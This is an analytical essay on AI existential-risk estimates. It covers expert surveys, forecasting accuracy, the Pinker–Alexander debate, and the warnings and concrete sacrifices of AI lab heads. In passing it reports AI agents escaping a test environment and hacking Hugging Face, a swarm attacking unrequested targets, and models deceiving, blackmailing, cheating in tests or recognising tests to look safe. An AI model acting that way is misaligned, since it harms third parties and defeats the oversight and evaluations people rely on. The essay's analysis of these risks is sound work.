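Other surveys have produced figures that seem irreconcilable with these. In April 2026, *Nature* cited one in which only 3 percent of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry. At the other extreme, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, found that they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. But these experts counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

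| Who answered | What they had to judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half said 10% or more |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | Median 2% |
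| 272 experts, 2026 | Chance of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030, for each risk | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| AI scientists, in the survey *Nature* cited | Their top worry | Extinction for 3% |

The same person could give all of these answers. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. People can choose only one answer to a "top worry" question, so a danger that everybody ranked second would score zero. Policy preferences are separate from both probability estimates and worries. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Somebody with a p(doom) of 2 percent could favor this, while somebody at 20 percent could oppose it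 because they think a slowdown would fail.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, and neither answer is enough to class those people as worriers or skeptics.

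Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others see future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. Respondents with the first view tended to know less about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as power and self-preservation. Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the concepts. That may help, but the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI are the ones who read about it. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

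### Superforecasters and specialists

One alternative to surveys of researchers, which are so sensitive to wording, is to ask people with a proven record of forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts, argued with each other and revised them. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 9 percent. In relative terms, they disagreed more about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent.

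Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon, and there is little evidence that it extends to technical subjects or to the distant future. The average opinion of specialists partly reflects who entered the field, since people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers.

The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them spend eight weeks reading, talking and looking for "cruxes". A crux is an event, usually one due by 2030, that would change somebody's mind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. Koçak and colleagues note that the two sides converged little.

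More recently, superforecasters have moved toward the experts, at least on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the same people's answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both groups rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20.

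In the same survey, both groups forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their medians were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Almost everyone expected too little

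In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The writer Benjamin Todd included his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem by December 2027. AI researchers did far worse. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of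 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It graded the other four as misses: Hinton said AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei said it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Musk said it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

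But the two results are compatible, because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are mostly bold claims with early dates, while Todd looked mainly at typical forecasts. Todd himself says that when the head of an AI company promised something in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

Todd's evidence makes it hard to dismiss concern about AI on the grounds that powerful systems are many decades away. It is much less informative about whether those systems will be dangerous. Most forecasters were badly wrong about what AI could do, but Todd points out that they correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

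The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a rough idea of how much the speed of progress matters. Its experts put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5 percent. When the institute told them to assume that AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, they said 10 percent. If they have badly underestimated the speed of progress and should adopt that assumption, their estimate doubles. That is a serious change, but 10 percent is still only half of the lower figure Alexander has given for human extinction, one in five, and nowhere near the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do, which faster progress on benchmarks won't settle.

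Healthy concern also depends on how much an action would reduce the risk, which is harder to forecast than the risk itself. In Alexander's example, forecasters say the economy will probably be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. This doesn't mean that a Democratic victory would harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 might be why they won. Similarly, governments might pause AI development only after something had gone badly wrong. Catastrophe could then be more likely in futures with a pause than in those without one, even if pausing always helped.

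The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can tell these things apart by having them forecast games of *Freeciv*. In this strategy game, researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision. Nobody can do that with the real world, so a claim that a policy would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent is even harder to check than the original 20 percent estimate.

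### Theory against observed behavior

If forecasting records can't settle what advanced AI would do, people have to rely on theory and on how today's models behave. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the theory has a poor record. He doubts the clean-sounding argument that training must produce a power-seeking AI, because he thinks such arguments about AI often turn out wrong and that people who don't build these systems every day badly underestimate how often. He says that in practice models pick up a variety of humanlike personalities from their training text, rather than one overriding goal.

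Defenders of the strict theory can point to the incidents of 2026, such as the AI-powered hack of Hugging Face's servers, as behavior it predicted, but the looser theory Amodei accepts predicts misbehavior too. Suppose the strict theory makes it 90 percent likely that models will sometimes break rules to finish a task, and the looser one makes it 80 percent likely. Seeing models do this should barely change anyone's mind about which theory is right. It would be much better evidence for the strict theory if models sought power in many unrelated settings, when their task gave them no reason to, and hid what they were doing.

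Some defenders of the theory argue that good behavior in today's models is no comfort, because the theory concerns AI that is capable enough to win. That is reasonable, but anyone who believes it should also give today's bad behavior less weight. Optimists are similarly inconsistent when they treat good behavior as proof of safety but dismiss every incident as a bug.

### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, during a public argument about much the same issues, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker wins over an audience.

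In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. Long chains are fragile. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, its conclusion is only about 3 percent likely when each assumption is 50 percent likely, but 33 percent likely when each is 80 percent likely, which is about as high as Alexander's own estimates go. So the length of the chain doesn't show that the risk is small, and critics have to say which assumptions are weak.

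It also matters whether a conclusion is supported by more than one line of argument. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, Yampolskiy's case that permanent control is impossible was a single nested argument, which can fail at any step. LeCun gave three parallel lines of argument that the risks are manageable. But pessimists' arguments on the podcast were only slightly longer on average than optimists', with 5.85 premises compared with 5.47.

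*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026) replied to Pinker's main arguments. One was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes all-powerful. Pinker sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answered that his argument doesn't depend on an all-powerful intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He also cited studies that found a general factor of ability in animals, and pointed out that AI models that are better at one mental task tend to be better at others.

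Then he went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as not being able to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do this. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but by September 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Problem.

Alexander's forecasts were clearly better than Pinker's. Pinker kept expecting AI to stall, and it didn't. But an AI solving a mathematical problem is weak evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because mathematics is one of the few subjects that don't require a laboratory. An AI would have to learn a lot about the physical world to design a new weapon or run a secret factory, and how quickly it could learn this is still an open question.

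Pinker's long reply in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the *AI 2027* passage in which drones hunt down the last survivors. Pinker remarks that 2027 was then about six weeks away, but acknowledges that *AI 2027* presented that year only as its authors' single most likely one and that their median dates were somewhat later. According to Todd, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate published forecasts of AI progress. We can infer little from its accuracy so far about the ending, which is set in mid-2030.

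Pinker also dismissed estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points", and Robbins (2026) counted this as a point to Pinker in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The criticism is fair when someone treats the difference between 25 and 30 percent as meaningful. But anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster is relying on some estimate of its probability, even if they never state it, and so is anyone who thinks the risk is too small to bother with.

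### How to judge a worrier or a skeptic

Readers who can't score somebody's p(doom) can still check whether that person has said in advance what would change their mind, which is one sign that they would notice being wrong. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposed that people who fear AI should "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspected that talk about the threat could always seem to be escalating without getting anywhere. The test is vague, as Valentine admitted, and after the past year's progress 2028 looks unlikely to feel like 2025, but readers can still hold worriers to it.

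By contrast, Yampolskiy says control must eventually fail, so no number of safe years would count against his claim. Skeptics can have the same problem. Someone who says that AI isn't "really" intelligent should be able to name a task that it won't be able to do by a given date.

Dated predictions are another good sign, especially when people will be around to check them. Shlegeris's estimate of "maybe 20%", which Wennerberg quotes, covers the period to November 2027 and includes major wars and released bioweapons as well as death, so survivors could check much of it. If none of these things happened, he would still get a respectable Brier score of 0.04, where 0 is perfect. The AI Futures Project's forecast that AI able to do the work of an AI lab's researchers will probably arrive in 2027 is more informative, because the forecasters think it likely and would score worse if it didn't happen.

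The last thing to look for is a record of updating. Todd published his misses and explained that he had been placing his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He says his forecasts improved once he stopped. But frequent updating isn't enough. According to Alexander, forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A good forecaster's revisions should roughly cancel out over time, because anyone who can already tell that next year's revision will be upward ought to make it now. The same test works on p(doom). If someone's estimate rises after every piece of news, including news that a safety technique worked, the news probably isn't the reason.

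## How have the heads of AI labs spoken about danger, and should they be believed?

Several heads of leading AI labs have been warning about extinction for a decade or more, some since before they had a lab. That makes it hard to believe they invented the danger to sell products. But a sincere warning can still be self-serving, and it doesn't show how much time or money the speaker would sacrifice to reduce the danger. What the labs have given up is better evidence of that.

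### Sam Altman

In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them. It might remove them to get the resources they use, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman wasn't sure that humanity could survive this, but he wrote, "I feel we should fight it." He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but assume that it was very far off.

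That December, Altman and Elon Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI, which promised to spread AI's benefits as widely as possible. In a launch interview, Altman argued that many AIs working together could stop a few bad actors, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than anything else. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered with a parable in which the world's elites, afraid that one country might monopolize atomic weapons, mail every household instructions for building them, and both hemispheres blow up within a week. Altman's remedy was for people misusing AI, but his blog post had mostly been about AI that nobody controls.

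When Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he sounded much milder. According to the *Transcript* of the hearing, he said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reports that when asked about his greatest fear, he said, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the existence of humanity back to him and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs and didn't correct the misunderstanding. Yet later that month he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which explicitly ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

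Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) begins "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. In 2015 Altman had warned that at about this point "things could get out of control very quickly", though he allowed that the change might be gradual. Ten years later he thought the change had begun, and was struck mainly by how normal life still felt. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

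The mood changed again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own training. He said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to adapt. But he was also looking forward to what would come after superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

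In September, Altman said that a shift toward safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). On November 30, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety measures improve. Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

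Altman's tone suggested that the danger from AI had fallen between 2015 and 2025, even though the technology he feared had come much closer. He may have had a decent reason to relax, because the chatbots of 2025 did little harm compared with what he had imagined. But his 2015 argument was about far more capable machines, so the lack of harm from chatbots shouldn't have reassured him much.

### Musk, Hassabis and the skeptics

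Musk has warned of danger more consistently than Altman, but his actions have been less consistent than his warnings. By 2015 he had called superintelligence humanity's greatest existential threat and given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research into the dangers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift could have funded both for five years. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and in the same month he incorporated his own AI lab, xAI. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated that he considers AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons.

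Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more restrained. In early 2023 he told *Time* that he advised against moving fast and breaking things with AI, and that May he signed the same statement on extinction as Altman and Amodei.

Other company heads have dismissed the danger. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Jensen Huang considers talk of extinction nonsense. LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs a $3 billion AI company and, according to Alexander, says he isn't worried.

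These three have money at stake too. Huang sells chips that might go unsold in a long slowdown. If Anthropic's profits are a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, Nvidia's are probably a better reason to discount Huang's reassurances, because it is easier to see how a belief that AI is safe helps to sell it than how a belief that it could cause extinction does.

### Anthropic's plan for three cases

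Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) in March 2023, when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. It acknowledged that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments has been wrong, "often laughably so". It then considered how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, and planned for three cases:

- In the optimistic case, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's feedback, are already mostly sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse and the disruption that a powerful technology brings even when it works.
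- In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility and preventing it will take a great deal of scientific work, but the work can succeed. Anthropic would try to do that work.
- In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control AI that is much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect the evidence for this and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such AI.

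The company gave no probabilities for the cases. It hoped experiments on increasingly capable models would show which one was true. Safety work helps most when the outcome is in real doubt, as the earlier table of survival odds showed, so a lab that specializes in such work is betting mainly on the intermediate case.

This is a fairly good plan for healthy concern, because Anthropic said in advance that the right response could be anything from carrying on to stopping. Its weakness is that the evidence may come late. The company itself warned that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until somebody had built very powerful AI. For example, a model might behave well in every test because it had learned to recognize tests. Anthropic therefore said it should assume it might be in the pessimistic case until it had enough evidence otherwise. But it didn't say how much evidence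 would be enough, and it would have to sound the alarm about its own most valuable product.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of "civilization-level damage", but most of Amodei's practical advice was about restraint. He asked people to avoid doomerism, acknowledge uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible". He wrote that AI might advance more slowly than he imagined and that people who doubt the risks might turn out to be right. He therefore wanted rules to be simple and to burden companies no more than necessary.

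Amodei didn't think this justified doing nothing. He said models had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, in reply to people who argue that AI, like a Roomba, has nowhere to get the impulse to turn on its owners. But he wanted much stronger measures to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". He thought "our odds are good" if people acted decisively and carefully.

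By June he thought some of that evidence had arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that "the risks are clearly here", and pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws endangered banks and critical infrastructure. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. Now Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes and need harsher rules, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

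Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

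He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that they could check whether the lab kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law makes some agreements between rivals difficult.
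- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei had said in January what would change his mind, and when he thought it had happened he changed his mind in public, as a person with healthy concern should. But he had also predicted one of his two reasons for changing it. He wrote that month that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic and would do so rapidly in the coming months. Someone who expects an acceleration shouldn't become much more worried when it happens as expected. Perhaps it happened sooner than he expected, or perhaps his estimate of the risk barely moved and he changed his view of which policies people would accept. In June he had complained that it was hard to persuade politicians who looked only at what AI could do at the time.

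Amodei's account of 2023 is less convincing. He thinks the pause proposed that year made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. Studying them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be true of laboratory research. But he also says that pacing would give society more time for public deliberation, which he calls "surely a good thing", and people could have used that time in 2023 as well.

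### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

In the November sequel, Amodei still ruled out a pause because he believed that safe AI is possible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are great. But he proposed a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful successors without people. He wanted a law to include this limit along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing.

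However, Betz (2026) reported in December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. So Amodei mainly objects to stopping alone, or to relying on a promise that nobody can check.

Amodei's position is therefore closer than it seems to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed ban would also be global and verified. But Amodei considers such a ban unlikely, though welcome, and plans for a world without one. He is right to do so if a ban can't be achieved. But what he says also affects whether it can, since politicians who hear the head of Anthropic call a pause infeasible have one less reason to attempt it.

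### Did they invent the danger to sell AI?

The crudest form of the hype charge is that lab heads exaggerate the danger to win customers, who will assume that an AI able to kill everyone could also run their business. Alexander calls this and two related charges "clearly false". His best evidence is how early the warnings began. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky, recorded in 62 pages, about strategy for dealing with superintelligence.

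Amodei's current proposals are nearly as old. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety and feared an arms race in which labs would neglect it. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. His suggestion is close to the second and third steps of Amodei's September plan. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

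Alexander also points out that people outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were academics. Hinton left Google before campaigning about the danger, and Bengio had no major AI company to promote. Others risked losing money to speak freely. Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

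This evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that the labs made the danger up, but a sincere warning can also be an advertisement. When Amodei writes that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", he is warning governments and also telling customers that Anthropic's model is extraordinary. Such warnings don't always reassure investors, though. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) raises hype as a possible motive but notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

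In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding. He thinks its leaders now seem to believe the myth. If so, proving that Amodei is sincere doesn't answer his criticism, and even a large sacrifice wouldn't refute it, because people who sincerely believe a myth also make sacrifices for it.

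Ball is right that journalists defer too easily to people who build AI. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to civilization, and researchers' forecasts of AI progress have often been poor. But he also says the story of AI destroying humanity was "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has certainly amplified that story, but much of it came from outside. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, a physicist.

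### Are they changing the subject?

Lennard mainly argues that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms AI is already doing. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centers was growing across the political spectrum and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe.

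Recent events explain the timing more simply. Amodei published his essay within days of Coxon's resignation and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Altman had written about extinction eleven years earlier, when nobody was protesting against AI data centers. So a wish to change the subject can't have produced these beliefs, but it could still affect when executives voice them and which questions they prefer to answer.

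Outsiders can't settle that without seeing what the executives say in private. Amodei's June essay counts somewhat against the charge, since much of it is about job losses and governments using AI for surveillance. He also says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centers cause. But he describes public hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic fears. People who live beside one and object to the noise or the water use might reasonably feel he has changed the subject.

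### Are they writing rules to suit themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often in a way that shuts out rivals. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accuses Amodei of this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits that the company already carries out, so its competitors would bear most of the new costs.

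Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks have supervisors at their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, and how much. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that while working beside its staff would sooner or later apply to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also cites a critic who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

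These objections to voluntary evaluators are serious, but they are weaker against the laws Amodei asks for, which would give evaluators legal backing. His June proposal also applies only above a threshold of computing power, so it would spare most small companies. In November he said federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Anthropic, agreed strongly with both points. A company that wanted regulation to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

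The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against pacing itself. If all labs slow down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Karpf says the current leader is Anthropic. Amodei presents this as an advantage of his plan, which he says would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But most people, honest or not, would propose a plan that reduced their own sacrifice, and a plan that threatened the leading company would have trouble getting its support. Whether the result is capture depends on the rules governments adopt and who can still compete under them.

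### Mowshowitz's opposite complaint

Mowshowitz's complaint is almost the reverse of Karpf's. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that Amodei tries to look like the sensible man in the middle by belittling people who are more worried. He considers "doomerism" a slur, and "quasi-religious" a way to lower people's status without answering them. He also finds such language a bit hypocritical from the head of a company named Anthropic.

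Amodei thinks sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 caused a political backlash. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by business and political interests, and partly on the passage of time, since people stop believing in a danger that hasn't happened yet. He admits that people worried about AI made mistakes, including the 2023 pause letter. But he thinks most of them have been extraordinarily restrained, and that "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." Amodei's essay has a section on "autonomy risks", a phrase that gives little hint that everyone could die.

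Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of attacking a position nobody holds. Amodei says the classic argument for doom assumes an AI obsessed with a single goal. Yudkowsky replies that he used an AI that wants only paperclips because it is the simplest case to explain, and that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would have just as much use for power. This correction is fair, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point that models have humanlike personalities, which may not pursue any set of goals so relentlessly. Mowshowitz expects this humanlike complexity to fall away as AI becomes more capable, but that is a prediction too.

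Amodei didn't name the people he was criticizing, so readers can't check whether he described them fairly. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this lets Amodei dismiss critics as cranks while keeping "plausible deniability". By September Amodei was himself warning of AI agents taking over the internet, which resembles the science-fiction language he had complained about in January.

### What have the labs given up?

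Karpf's simplest charge is that Amodei warns about a race he is winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei doesn't deny that he is competing. His defense is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a lab shows that it can adopt careful practices and still succeed, and pushes others to copy them. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some recruits name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear.

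This defense fits almost any behavior. A cautious company that believed in the Race to the Top would want money and customers, and so would a company that cared only about money. The share sale is therefore weak evidence about Amodei's motives. Choices that lose the company money are better evidence, if a lab head who put revenue first would be unlikely to make them.

The labs have delayed some of their work. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was mostly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei had called for 60. OpenAI paused training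 again in September after a model broke out of its test environment, and it delayed the launch of its Astra model that month to strengthen safeguards.

| Action | Cost to the company | Other reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, July and September 2026 | Lost training time | It had just lost control of its own agents |
| OpenAI delays Astra, September 2026 | Later sales | The model had to meet a cybersecurity threshold |
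| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | Less secrecy | It helps Anthropic's reputation and its case for a law |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Better security protects a valuable model from thieves |
| Anthropic waits before using new models for research | 14 days per model | It supports the case for a speed limit on everyone |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Amodei puts safety ahead of revenue. If he does, there might be an 80 percent chance that he would delay a model by six weeks. If he doesn't, the chance might still be 40 percent, because a stolen model would also be a commercial disaster. Seeing the delay should then raise the reader's confidence to about 67 percent. A six-month delay would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 50 percent if he puts safety first and 5 percent if he doesn't,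 the reader's confidence should rise to about 91 percent.

All these numbers are guesses, but they show why small sacrifices should persuade people only a little. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, though, thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances decide for it, so outsiders can't tell what it would have chosen.

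Musk's record looks worse by this standard. His $10 million gift in 2015 was generous and gave him no obvious advantage, but he started a new lab in the same month that he signed a call for a pause, and the two are hard to reconcile. Altman's work on safety is harder to assess, because OpenAI made its clearest sacrifices just after its own systems had failed, when even a company that cared little about extinction might have stopped to fix them.

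The 14-day wait is probably the most revealing item in the table. Amodei had asked for 60 days, but Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that when it acted alone. He may well be right that a longer wait would let less careful rivals pull ahead. But in that case his warnings, however sincere, are a poor guide to what Anthropic will do by itself.

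## How do AI researchers and lab employees respond to pessimism?

AI researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly respond by trying to prevent it. Some work on safety inside a lab, while others resign, organize their colleagues or campaign from outside. Few seem to give up, and the fatalism that does exist in the labs is mostly about the race between labs. Employees who think AI development will continue with or without them have little reason to stop building it.

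### Staying in the lab

Evan Hubinger still leads Anthropic's alignment science team, although he puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), a sarcastic collection of remarks by worried insiders, points out that making such a plan is his job. That is a good reason for him to stay, because if he left, Anthropic would still train its next model, but with one fewer senior person working on how to control it.

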